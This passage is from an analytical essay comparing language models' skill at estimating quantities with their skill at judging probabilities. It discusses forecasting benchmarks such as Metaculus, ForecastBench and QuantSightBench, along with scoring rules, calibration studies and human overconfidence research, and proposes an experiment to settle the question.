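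FutureSearch also ranks its own agent first on its own benchmark. That agent combines several runs, including one by Claude Opus 5, so comparing it with single models isn't quite fair. But the company's commercial interest is in its agent's rank, and a bias in that rank would hardly affect how the other models' binary and numeric scores compare. FutureSearch's bot also came second of 284 in Metaculus's summer 2026 bot tournament, which FutureSearch doesn't run.

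### Narrow ranges and published figures

Most of the numeric questions described so far have a fairly narrow range of plausible answers. For example, a bot forecasting next month's gasoline price can look up the latest price, and the national average usually moves by only a few per cent in a month. Metaculus asked its spring 2026 questions between January and mid-April, and all were settled by the end of May, so most quantities had little time to change.

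Forecasting contests and Fermi benchmarks therefore involve errors of very different sizes. A single-number forecast of $3.00 for April 2026, when the price was about $4.10, would be a bad miss, but its order-of-magnitude error is only −0.14 and its fp-score would be 0.95. The frontier model's median error on realFP was a factor of six, which here would mean answering about 70 cents or $25. A bot that can look up the current price would hardly ever do that, so better numeric forecasts in 2026 are compatible with large errors on Fermi problems.

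Access to search explains part of the difference. GPT-4's score on realFP tripled when Rahgouy and colleagues supplied the facts that the annotators had used, and a bot in a forecasting contest can find many of the facts it needs by searching. Search also helps on yes-or-no questions. Wang and colleagues tested eight models on 287 of them. On their scale, a perfect score is 100, and always answering 50% scores 50. The best model scored 55 without search, and the five leading models scored 57 to 58 with it.

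Defenders can reply that people who need an estimate can let the model search too. That's a good reply when someone has published a recent figure, as is true for many everyday quantities. If no one has measured anything close to the quantity, the model has to build the estimate from other facts and assumptions, as in a Fermi problem.

The Metaculus scores are also relative to the Pros, who may find quantities harder than probabilities too. If both teams put most of their probability on values ten times too low, the bots could still score zero. So the tournaments can show that bots no longer lag behind people on numeric questions in particular, but not that bots' numeric forecasts are as trustworthy as their probabilities.

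### Numeric questions with larger answers

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) comes closest to a forecasting test over many orders of magnitude. Its 1,000 numeric questions were generated from news articles and have answers ranging from below 1 to above 100,000. Eleven models had to give a 90% interval for each answer and could search about 320,000 articles from January to August 2025. The questions were settled between September 2025 and January 2026.

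The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a coverage of 79.1%, and the models generally did worse on larger numbers. Most models' intervals contained the true value more than 80% of the time when it was between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of the time when it was above 100,000. Several models were below 50% in that higher range. Qin and Andriushchenko also calculated a Winkler interval score on the logarithms of the values. For answers above 100,000, most models scored worse than 10, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 23.7. An interval that contained the true value would have to span at least ten orders of magnitude to score that badly, so most of the penalty must come from intervals that missed it.

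These results fit the first view better than the second, because the models made large errors even though they could search. But the size groups are hard to interpret because they depend on the units in the question. For example, one question asks for the 2025 silver supply deficit in millions of ounces, so the answer, 117.6, counts as a number in the hundreds, although the deficit was more than 100 million ounces. Some of the worst misses may be unit mistakes, such as answering 1.2 when the question calls for 1,200,000.

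A question can also have a narrow range of plausible answers even when answers across the benchmark vary widely. Another benchmark question was how many deaths from the June 2025 Air India crash would be confirmed by October. News reports from the summer already gave a toll close to the final 260, so a model that found them had little left to estimate.

The models are also older than those in BTF-3, and Qin and Andriushchenko found that newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally had better coverage than their predecessors. Their study included no binary questions or human forecasters, so it doesn't show whether the same models would have done better on probabilities, or whether people would have done better on the same quantities.

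A stronger test of whether the gap has closed would use numeric questions on which informed people could reasonably disagree by a factor of a hundred. An example is how many people a newly detected disease will infect in its first year, when both 500 and 50,000 seem possible. The same systems could estimate the probability that the number will pass 5,000. With a few hundred such questions, researchers could compare the two skills on the same events, and the systems couldn't infer the approximate answer from a recent figure.

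## The view that the two skills cannot be ranked without fixing the task

The third view is that "models are worse at quantities than at probabilities" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the questions, the scoring rule and the baseline. In the earlier example of the newly detected disease, "How many people will it infect?" and "How likely is it to infect more than 5,000 people?" are questions about the same unknown number, and a full answer to the first also answers the second.

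### One forecast scored both ways

Suppose a model gives the probability that infections will exceed each of four thresholds, and the disease goes on to infect 40,000 people.

| Threshold | Probability of more | Result | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 95% | more | 0.0025 |
| 1,000 | 70% | more | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 30% | more | 0.49 |
| 100,000 | 5% | not more | 0.0025 |

The four Brier scores add up to 0.585. Suppose the model had instead answered with a distribution: 5% on 100 infections or fewer, 25% on 101 to 1,000, 40% on 1,001 to 10,000, 25% on 10,001 to 100,000, and 5% on anything higher. These are the same beliefs, because each range's probability is the difference between two neighbouring rows of the table. Its ranked probability score is 0.05² + 0.30² + 0.70² + 0.05², which is also 0.585.

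The same holds for the continuous ranked probability score, which *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) describes as the Brier score integrated over all thresholds.

How well the model did on the disease question depends on which part of its answer one looks at. Its probability was nearly perfect at 100,000 infections but much worse than an answer of 50% at 10,000. Its median, interpolated on a logarithmic scale, was about 3,200 infections. As a Fermi estimate, that is too low by a factor of 13 and has an fp-score of 0.63.

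The choice of baseline matters just as much. The model's average Brier score over the four thresholds is 0.146, which is 42% better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. But it is only 2.5% better than the 0.15 from putting 20% on each of the five ranges, which requires no knowledge of the questions. BTF-3's binary and numeric columns were hard to compare for the same reason.

A model with accurate probabilities at every threshold would have an accurate distribution, and the median of that distribution would be a good estimate of the quantity. So if models are good at probabilities and poor at quantities, as the first view holds, either their probabilities are good only at the thresholds people usually ask about, or they give conflicting answers to equivalent questions.

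### A ranking that reverses with the scoring rule

Some evidence supports the first possibility. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, built forecasting questions from computer-played games of Freeciv, an open-source empire-building game. Each model read a report on the state of a game and forecast its future. A binary question might be whether the Romans' treasury would be larger at turn 180 than at turn 60. For the matching numeric question, the model forecast the treasury at turn 180 as five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th.

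The study then compared models' performance on general benchmarks with their forecasting accuracy, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 (opposite rankings) to +1 (identical rankings). The correlation was +0.45 on the binary questions but −0.42 on the numeric questions at the longest forecasting horizon, where the more capable models tended to do worse.

To rule out a difference between the questions, Merrill and colleagues also calculated Brier scores from the numeric forecasts, using the median outcome as the threshold. For the four quantities that often decline during a game, such as treasury and territory, the correlation was +0.50 with the Brier score and −0.51 with the continuous ranked probability score. Both correlations use the same forecasts from 28 models.

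The reversal comes from the high percentiles of the forecasts. More capable models detected fast growth sooner and raised their 90th percentiles to follow it. This improved their probabilities at ordinary thresholds but left their high percentiles far above the outcome when the growth broke off. A single Brier score cannot exceed 1, but the continuous score adds up the error at every threshold between the outcome and the forecast. In a forecast of Brazilian inflation in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilize prices, but still followed the trend and gave medians about seven million times too high.

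The reversal doesn't depend on the choice of one threshold. In forecasts of American measles seasons from 1928 to 1962, made 16 weeks ahead, the more capable models had better Brier scores at all nine thresholds tested, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes, but worse continuous scores. Since the continuous score is a sum over thresholds, most of their extra error was presumably at case counts above the 90th percentile. High counts also get a lot of weight on an ordinary scale, where the range from 100,000 to a million cases is 100 times as wide as the range from 1,000 to 10,000. On a logarithmic scale the two ranges would count equally, and the ranking of the models might change again.

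The correlation also depends on the questions. It was −0.62 in simulated epidemics that grew exponentially until an intervention, +0.61 in artificial series with steady growth and the same kind of crash, and +0.67 at the shortest horizon in the Freeciv games.

These results compare models with each other, not one model's skill at quantities with its skill at probabilities. But if changing the scoring rule can reverse which models look better, a comparison of two skills measured with different rules is poorly supported.

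### Small probabilities are magnitudes

Errors in the estimated probabilities of rare events can distort decisions even when they barely change a Brier score. Suppose a disaster has a true chance of 0.1% and would cost $1 billion, but a model puts the chance at 1%. The error adds only (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081 to the model's expected Brier score. But a planner who relies on the model would calculate an expected loss of $10 million instead of the correct $1 million.

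The Brier score is so lenient here because it counts only the plain difference between two probabilities. Saying 50.9% when the true chance is 50% also costs 0.000081, although that error would hardly affect any decision. The logarithmic score separates the two cases. Its expected penalty is:

expected log penalty = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Under the logarithmic score, the expected penalty is 0.0067 for stating 1% when the true probability is 0.1%, and 0.00016 for stating 50.9% when it is 50%. The first penalty is about 40 times as large, although both errors are 0.9 percentage points. Even so, 0.0067 is only 0.67 points on Metaculus's head-to-head scale. The logarithmic score doesn't measure order-of-magnitude error either. An estimate of 0.01% for the 0.1% event, ten times too low, would have an expected penalty of only 0.0014, though it could lead a planner to neglect a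 serious risk.

A test would also need many questions to detect tenfold errors in the probabilities of rare events. If 100 independent events each have a 0.1% chance of happening, there is a 90% chance that none of them will. A forecaster who said 1% each time would then score almost as well as one who said 0.1%. A third of the binary questions in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament resolved yes, so a model could match the professional forecasters there and still be wrong by a factor of ten on most rare events.

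Work on weather forecasting suggests that the best way to estimate the probability of a rare event may be to model the underlying quantity. *Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) compares two statistical methods for estimating the probability that a variable exceeds a threshold. One learns only from records of whether it did, and the other models the variable's whole distribution. With a fixed amount of data, the first method eventually gets worse as the threshold rises, because the records contain fewer cases of the event. The second can still learn from every measurement below the threshold. The result concerns simple statistical models, not language models, but it shows that estimating quantities and judging rare probabilities can be much the same skill.

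### People are more overconfident when they choose the interval

The other possibility was that models, like people, give conflicting answers to equivalent questions. Psychologists have found that people's confidence is often fairly realistic when they judge whether a statement is true, such as that Burma has more than 10 million inhabitants, but that they are extremely overconfident when they have to produce an interval. Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003) note in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* that intervals meant to be 100% certain often contain only about 40% of the true values.

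Part of this could be a statistical illusion. *Overconfidence* (1999) points out that some common analyses mix real bias with effects that are inevitable whenever judgments are imperfect, and describes three experiments designed to separate the two. According to Hansson and colleagues, earlier comparisons also weren't quite fair, because the probability questions usually concerned one side of the distribution ("more than 10 million") while the intervals concerned both.

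Their own experiment removed that difference. Twenty students each produced 120 intervals for the populations of randomly chosen countries, 40 at each of three confidence levels (50%, 75% and 100%). Twenty other students saw the same intervals and judged the probability that each contained the true population. This second group was overconfident by about 10 percentage points on average, and the first group was significantly more overconfident (p = 0.004). When the second group then produced their own intervals for the same countries, they became about as overconfident as the first. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004) reports two experiments in which judging the intervals almost eliminated overconfidence.

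Hansson and colleagues explain the difference by supposing that people recall a few similar cases and treat them as representative. Someone asked for Burma's population might recall the populations of three other Asian countries. If they say they are certain that Burma's falls between the smallest and largest of these, they will be right only about half the time. Burma is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth among the four countries, and it falls outside the range if it ranks first or fourth.

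To judge a given interval, the person recalls three countries and counts how many fall inside it. That share is rough but right on average, so the same small sample gives a nearly unbiased probability but an interval that is much too narrow. *The naïve intuitive statistician* (2007) develops this theory further, and *A naïve sampling model of intuitive confidence intervals*, a doctoral thesis, adds that overconfidence increases with age for intervals but not for probability judgments.

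Another possible explanation is that people are used to giving narrow ranges in conversation, where they are more useful than wide ones, and carry that habit into experiments that ask for 90% certainty. Language models learn from text written by people with this habit, so this explanation might apply to them more directly than one based on the limits of human memory.

### Knowing the order without the scale

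People can know which of two quantities is larger without knowing the size of either. Brown and Siegler (1993) based a theory of estimation on this distinction in *Metrics and Mappings*. The "metric" is knowledge of the scale and range of a set of quantities, and the "mapping" is knowledge of their order.

*Understanding and Improving Real-world Quantitative Estimation* describes an experiment in which people estimated the populations of 99 countries, studied the true figures for 24 of them, and then estimated all 99 again. Their estimates for the other 75 countries became 48% more accurate, but their ranking of the countries hardly improved. In a second experiment, people's rankings improved when the figures they studied contradicted their belief that European countries are large and Asian countries small, and got worse when the figures supported it.

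The threshold in a probability question can hint at the scale of the quantity, as can the bounds on Metaculus's numeric questions. For example, someone who knows that a country has 5,000 people is unlikely to ask whether it has more than 10 million. When the two formats are compared, some of a model's apparent skill with probabilities could therefore come from hints in the thresholds people chose.

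### Format effects in language models

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest counterpart to the interval experiment in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. They told 11 models a person's sex and minimum age, then asked for the age at death and the probability that this guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The models chose the centre of the interval but not its width. The researchers took the correct probabilities from life tables.

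The five reasoning models averaged 53.5% confidence and were right 54.2% of the time. The six ordinary chat models were overconfident, averaging 66.5% confidence but being right 52.8% of the time. The reasoning models' average looks much better than Epstein and colleagues' result, in which models' 99% intervals contained the answer only 65% of the time, but the questions and most of the models were different, and lifespans are unusually well documented. The 11 models were also overconfident on the narrowest intervals. They averaged 34.2% confidence that their guesses were within one year of the answer, but only 9.6% were.

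Two other results suggest that models, like people, are more realistic about answers they didn't produce. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) adds up models' confidence in each of the four options of a multiple-choice question, which should total 100%. The totals ranged from about 198% to 315% when the conversation presented each option as the model's own answer, and from 135% to 243% when the user supplied the answer. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) reports that asking for confidence separately from the answer reduced overconfidence on difficult tasks.

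Models' probabilities can also conflict with each other. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities for the options in a request. The probability Jev gave an option differed by 0.09 on average between yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. For questions with three options, its separate yes-or-no probabilities added up to 1.14 on average.

It isn't clear that such conflicts make forecasts much worse. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models were highly consistent when one outcome implied another, as passing 10,000 infections implies passing 1,000. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), removing all contradictions from GPT-5.1's forecasts with the smallest possible changes barely improved their Brier score. Probabilities can be perfectly consistent even when the whole distribution is too high or too low.

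### Decisions that fix the task

A good reply to the third view is that people who use estimates usually have a decision to make, and the decision fixes the task. Suppose a health official is preparing for the new disease. If the official plans to open an emergency hospital only when infections are likely to pass 10,000, the official needs the probability that they will. If the official is ordering vaccine, and each missing dose costs nine times as much as each unused one, the best order is the 90th percentile of the doses needed. If the official has to budget for the average cost of treatment, the official needs the mean.

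The best forecaster for one of these decisions may not be the best for the other. In the worked example, the model gave a 5% chance of more than 100,000 infections. If outcomes in that range average 500,000 infections, they add 25,000 to the expected total, about two thirds of it. An error in that 5% would therefore greatly affect the budget but not the decision about the emergency hospital.

A general score can hide how the ranking depends on the task. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves that the continuous ranked probability score is the same for two distributions whose squared errors have the same total across thresholds, even if the errors occur at different thresholds. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* notes that scorers can give some thresholds more weight than others and justify the weights on economic grounds. With those weights, they can determine which form of answer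 leads to decisions with the smallest losses.

So the third view is right that the two skills cannot be ranked in general, but wrong if it means they cannot be ranked even for a particular decision. A ranking for one decision may not hold for another.

### An experiment that would settle it

In the Freeciv benchmark, the same models answer binary and numeric questions about the same quantities from the same report, which provides much of what a direct comparison needs. Merrill and colleagues used these paired questions mainly to compare models with each other. A decisive experiment would compare performance on the two question types, using real-world quantities whose plausible values span several powers of ten.

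| Form of answer | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Number | How many people will the disease infect in its first year? |
| Distribution | Give the 1st, 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th, 90th and 99th percentiles. |
| Threshold probability | How likely is it to infect more than 1,000? |
| Given interval | How likely is the number to be between 800 and 20,000? |

The controls could follow those in *Probability Contracts* (2026). *Probability Contracts* fixes the event, the evidence and the meaning of each output in advance, then scores the answers for accuracy, consistency and the losses from the resulting decisions. Every model would get the same documents, with no live search, and questions that state the units. It would answer each question in a new conversation so that it couldn't copy an earlier answer. The intervals in the last row would come from other runs of the same model, as they came from other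 students in the human experiment.

The choice of thresholds can give the model a hint about the quantity. One solution is to use the same thresholds for every quantity, such as every half power of ten from 1 to 10 billion. That makes 21 threshold questions per quantity, so each model should also get 21 attempts at estimating the number directly. Otherwise the threshold probabilities might be more accurate only because the model used more computation to produce them.

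Researchers could then assemble the threshold probabilities into a distribution and compare it with the one the model gave directly, using the ranked probability score on a logarithmic scale. They could also compare the medians of both distributions with the model's single-number estimate. If the threshold answers gave clearly more accurate medians, the direct estimates would be leaving out information the models hold about quantities, and users could get better estimates by asking for probabilities. If all three were equally accurate, the gap in published results would probably come from the questions and scoring rules. If the medians agreed but the direct distributions were too narrow, that would suggest a problem with the stated uncertainty rather than with the scale of the estimates.

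About 500 quantities would be enough to detect an average difference of 0.1 orders of magnitude between two forms of answer with 80% power, assuming the differences on individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.8. The same data would also provide some evidence about whether the model's probabilities for rare events are right. For most of the quantities, there will be some value that the model gives about a 1% chance of being exceeded. If those probabilities are right, about five of the outcomes should exceed their values. If the true chance is 0.1%, probably none or one will.

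## How far the models' probability record can be trusted

Supporters of all three views accept that the best AI systems now judge probabilities well. Besides the Metaculus contests, the main evidence is ForecastBench, a benchmark that the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2024. Its scores show AI systems catching up with the best human forecasters, but critics dispute how much of this progress comes from the systems' own judgment.

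### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench issues 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. A program generates half of them, the "dataset questions", by filling in templates from public data. One was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold the 400 m medley world record a month later. The other half, the "market questions", come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. One was whether US authorities would report 10,000 or more cases of H5 bird flu before 2026. The institute updates the scores every night as outcomes become known, and weights the two halves equally.

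The human standard comes from about 40 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, who answered one set of questions in July 2024. Newer models answer different questions, so the institute adjusts Brier scores for question difficulty. It measures the difficulty of a market question by the Brier score of the market price, read as a probability.

In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 and the superforecasters scored 0.081. GPT-4.5 achieved 60% of the possible improvement over always answering 50%, and the superforecasters achieved 68%. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so they were compared indirectly, through other models. Bastani and colleagues projected that models would match the superforecasters in November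 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

The gap seems to have closed a little sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The top system, from Cassi AI, splits each question into sub-questions, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

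The p-value for the difference in overall accuracy was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems. With p-values this high, the data are compatible with equal skill but don't establish it, because a real difference can easily go undetected in a small sample, and only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have been settled. The institute calls parity "likely" and says the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

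### Forecasts and market prices

ForecastBench's main leaderboard allows any tools, and its market questions come with the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due. GPT-4.5 mostly copied that price. Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between its forecasts and the prices, and it gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Market prices are usually accurate, so a model that copies them scores well without estimating the probabilities itself.

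Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out how well a pure copier would do. The table uses the benchmark's published scale, on which higher is better:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √adjusted Brier score)

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions, August 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Always answering 50% | 50 |
| The institute's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
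| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Dominus also tested 527 entries individually. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and after a correction for running so many tests, none did significantly better. This test used the price on the due date, ten days later than the price the forecasters saw. Systems with web search could look up the later price, but the others were compared with a price that reflected information they didn't have. About a quarter of the entries on the leaderboard scored better than they would have by copying the older price, though Dominus didn't test whether chance could explain those leads.

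The superforecasters don't pass the corrected test either. Their average Brier score was 0.0173 better than the market's, with a 95% interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354. Cassi's was 0.0220 better, with an interval from 0.0055 to 0.0403. Dominus argues that these two results need no correction because other people had singled out both forecasters beforehand. This argument holds for the superforecasters but is weaker for Cassi, which the institute had singled out because it topped a long leaderboard. The market is also hard to beat by much, since half the questions have prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. The analysis therefore gives little reason to rank the best AI system below the superforecasters. It also shows that most entries would have done better by submitting the market price.

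Results for plain models are worse. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, measured how much adding a model's forecast to the market price improves predictions. Over 25 rounds of ForecastBench, it raised the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome by about 0.001, and newer models did no better than old ones. Superforecasters' forecasts raised it by about 0.09. On Metaculus's head-to-head scale, these gains would be 0.1 and 9 points.

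The human figure comes from 23 people and 56 questions in a single round, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. The institute ran most of the models itself, with simple prompts. Systems that did their own research seemed to add somewhat more, but Vaticinus, which also develops forecasting systems, calls that result fragile.

Some AI forecasters do seem to make money from mispriced markets. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a startup founder whose system had reportedly turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. This is compatible with Dominus's result, because a trader can choose to bet only where the price looks wrong, while ForecastBench averages over every question. But the profit claim is one founder's account, and people whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about their results.

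Many people ask a model for a probability because no market has priced the question. The score of 51.5 without a price is discouraging for them, although it covers models going back to 2024 that had no search tools. The institute told Dominus that it plans to retire the leaderboard on which models forecast without seeing prices, which would make this ability harder to track.

### Good Judgment's criticisms

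Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in people continuing to forecast better than AI. But most of its criticisms can be checked, and the institute had already acknowledged several of them.

The main complaint in Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* is that AI systems improve every month while the human score dates from July 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although research has found that teams do better. The Forecasting Research Institute agrees that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and has announced a new superforecaster round for fall 2026. Good Judgment replies that another one-off round would only produce another score that goes out of date. It would prefer a continuing contest with updates and with questions from real decision-makers.

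This objection applies only in part to the Metaculus contests, because professionals and bots answer the same new questions each time. Wilson reports that the professionals' combined forecasts were ahead by only 0.26 points in summer 2026.

Good Judgment also thinks the questions favour AI. The institute accepts this for dataset questions, which reward looking up data and calculating base rates, so it puts more weight on Cassi's result on market questions. But some market questions are similar, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which Good Judgment calls a dataset question "in market clothing".

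The number of entries is another problem, because with enough attempts some system will eventually pass the human score by luck, as one superforecaster points out in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The institute waits 50 days before ranking a new system, which makes a lucky result less likely but still possible. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the results on the dataset questions, where 17 submissions were ahead of the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in July.

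Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten it. Before the September 2025 cut, for example, they put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market's figure was in the low 90s. If that figure was 92%, their Brier score was better by only 0.0064. The Federal Reserve makes about eight scheduled decisions a year, so it would take a long time to show that an advantage this small is reliable.

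### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest, open to people and machines, with new topical questions every week. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on August 20, 2026, an AI system led the summer cup and AI systems held five of the top ten places. When the cup ended in September, AI systems held the top two places. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that no AI had won the cup before.

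The cup avoids ForecastBench's problem of comparing answers to different questions from different years. But it ranks entrants by total points, which rewards answering many questions and keeping the answers up to date, and that's easier for a program than for a person with a job. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches and doesn't think they prove that models are equal to human forecasters. A year earlier, though, de Neufville had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

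### Calibration on yes-or-no questions

*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) cites three earlier studies in which the probabilities that models stated were often overconfident.

A common remedy is Platt scaling, which corrects a forecaster's probabilities after the fact. It works on log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no:

corrected log-odds = a + b × stated log-odds

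Analysts fit a and b to past forecasts and their outcomes. If b is below 1, the correction moves forecasts towards 50%, which helps an overconfident forecaster. If b is above 1, it moves them towards 0 or 100%, which helps one who hedges too much.

When Metaculus applied such a correction to bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025, their Brier scores improved by an average of 0.016 on binary questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. The binary gain equals a year of progress at the rate Bastani and colleagues measured on ForecastBench. The bots' raw probabilities were therefore noticeably miscalibrated, and a simple formula could partly correct them. The best systems of 2026 may have less to gain, because their developers can build the correction in.

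The correction is risky for rare events. With a = 0 and b = 0.7, it lowers a forecast of 95% to 89%, but raises one of 1% to about 4%. The past forecasts used to set b are mostly about common events, so they offer almost no evidence on whether a 1% forecast should be quadrupled.

### Distant events

Most of the record concerns the near future. Over a few months the current situation is a good guide, and Metaculus reminds its own bots in their prompt that the world usually changes slowly. This advice is less useful for forecasts decades ahead, and forecasters can't learn from their mistakes until the outcomes are known.

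Human forecasters have the same problem. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts estimated long-term risks to humanity and answered shorter-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 questions settled by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate. Three years of results therefore gave no reason to prefer either group's estimates of long-term risks.

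### Rare events

ForecastBench includes many unlikely events, as the market prices near 0% and 100% show. But a Brier score barely distinguishes a forecast of 1% from one of 0.1%, and each event has only one outcome, so nobody learns its true probability.

Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, avoided this problem by using computer games. They saved 15 cities at two points each in Micropolis, an open-source version of SimCity, and replayed every saved game 1,000 times with different random numbers. The share of replays in which an event happened, such as a particular disaster, gave its true probability. Then 24 models read a report on each city and forecast the same events.

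On the 940 questions where the true probability was above zero but at most 5%, every model's forecasts were too high on average. The true average was 1.5%, while the models' averages ranged from 5% to 30%, about three to 20 times as high. No model scored better than a constant answer of 5% would have. The more capable models overestimated less. On 300 similar questions about Freeciv games, the models' averages ranged from 13% to 34%, while the true average was 2%.

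Part of this bias comes from how the researchers chose the questions. Suppose fires have a 1% chance in half of the cities and 9% in the rest, and nobody can tell from the report which cities are which. Answering 5% for every city would be perfectly calibrated, but if a researcher keeps only the cities where fires are rare, the answers look five times too high. The models saw only a summary of each game, so some overestimation was inevitable. The constant 5% also had an unfair advantage, because choosing it required knowing that all of these events are rare.

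A fairer comparison is with the average frequency of the same event in other cities or games, which doesn't use that knowledge. In Micropolis, 16 of the 24 models beat this average, but in Freeciv only nine did. Those nine gave the lowest probabilities overall, for common events as well as rare ones, so their low answers don't show that they recognized which events were rare.

Lee and colleagues also ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings, with 50 Micropolis questions in a prompt, and found that the size of the bias depended on how they asked. A frontier model that reasons at length about one question may do much better. The study is still a reason to distrust a model's quick answer of 5% for something that might have a 1% chance.

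Models can also miss rare events altogether. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) describes a test on armed conflicts in which GPT-4o never predicted an escalation in 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland. Five escalations happened, including the one in Israel in October 2023. A simple statistical model that wasn't told the countries' names predicted all five, but also raised about 17 false alarms. However, GPT-4o is an old model, and the test scored only yes-or-no answers. If each case has a 4% chance of escalating, "no" is always the most accurate answer, so GPT-4o's answers don't show what probabilities it would have given.

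### Conditional questions and AI progress

Decisions often depend on conditional probabilities, such as how likely a recession is if a bill passes. Alexander writes that in tests by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year ago, models did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. In the Freeciv games, Lee and colleagues told models one true fact about the future and asked them to forecast again. Where the fact should have mattered, the models usually moved their forecasts in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. On average, the new forecasts were no more accurate than the old ones.

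AI progress is another subject on which a good general record may not carry over. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous problems in mathematics, that year. AI then solved one. One such miss proves little, because events with a 5% chance sometimes happen. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, along with the general public, had underestimated progress the most. Faster progress than expected makes many forecasts wrong at once, so averaging a forecaster's answers to many questions about AI would not remove the error.

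## Whether models know how uncertain their quantity estimates are

In most tests, the intervals that models give for a quantity contain the true value much less often than the stated confidence implies. Newer models respond better to the confidence level that the user asks for, but even the frontier models of 2026 tend to give intervals that are too narrow.

### FermiEval

Epstein and colleagues divided their Science Olympiad questions into 500 for fitting corrections and 500 for testing. They tested small, cheap models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a fast version of xAI's Grok. Each model gave intervals at confidence levels of 90%, 95%, 99% and 99.8%, with whole powers of ten as endpoints. Both endpoints could be the same if the model assigned a high enough probability to one power of ten.

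The 99% intervals contained the true answer only about 65% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained it 63% of the time at 90% confidence, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. Its 99% intervals should have missed a tenth as often as its 90% intervals, but they missed about equally often. With 500 questions, each figure is uncertain by about 4 percentage points, so the differences between them could easily be due to chance.

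When GPT-4o-mini's 99% intervals missed, the truth was on average about three powers of ten beyond the end of the interval, though a few enormous misses may account for much of this. This estimate comes from the model's average Winkler score of 238. At 99% confidence, the score adds 200 points for each power of ten between the interval and the truth, and 36% of the intervals missed. Errors in the answer key could keep even a perfectly calibrated model's coverage below 99%, but about a third of the key would have to be wrong to explain coverage of 65%.

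### Intervals that ignore the requested confidence

Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, tested a wider range of confidence levels, from 60% to 95%. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini nearly 7,000 questions with numeric answers, repeating each question five times at each level. The questions came from financial reports, medical exams and MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's coverage with the basic prompt.

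| Questions | 60% requested | 80% requested | 95% requested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial | 17.0% | 18.3% | 21.1% |
| Medical | 60.4% | 60.6% | 60.3% |
| MMLU | 68.9% | 68.1% | 67.1% |

Testing only one confidence level could be misleading. On the medical questions, GPT-4o-mini would look almost perfectly calibrated if it were tested only on 60% intervals. The very low scores on the financial questions may reflect missing information, because the prompts apparently left out the reports the questions were about.

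Bahaj and colleagues also report almost no correlation between the requested confidence and the width of the interval. This is weaker evidence than the flat coverage, because the true answers range from about minus 2 billion to nearly 10 trillion. Differences in scale between questions could hide a real widening of each interval as the requested confidence rises.

### The perception-tunnel hypothesis

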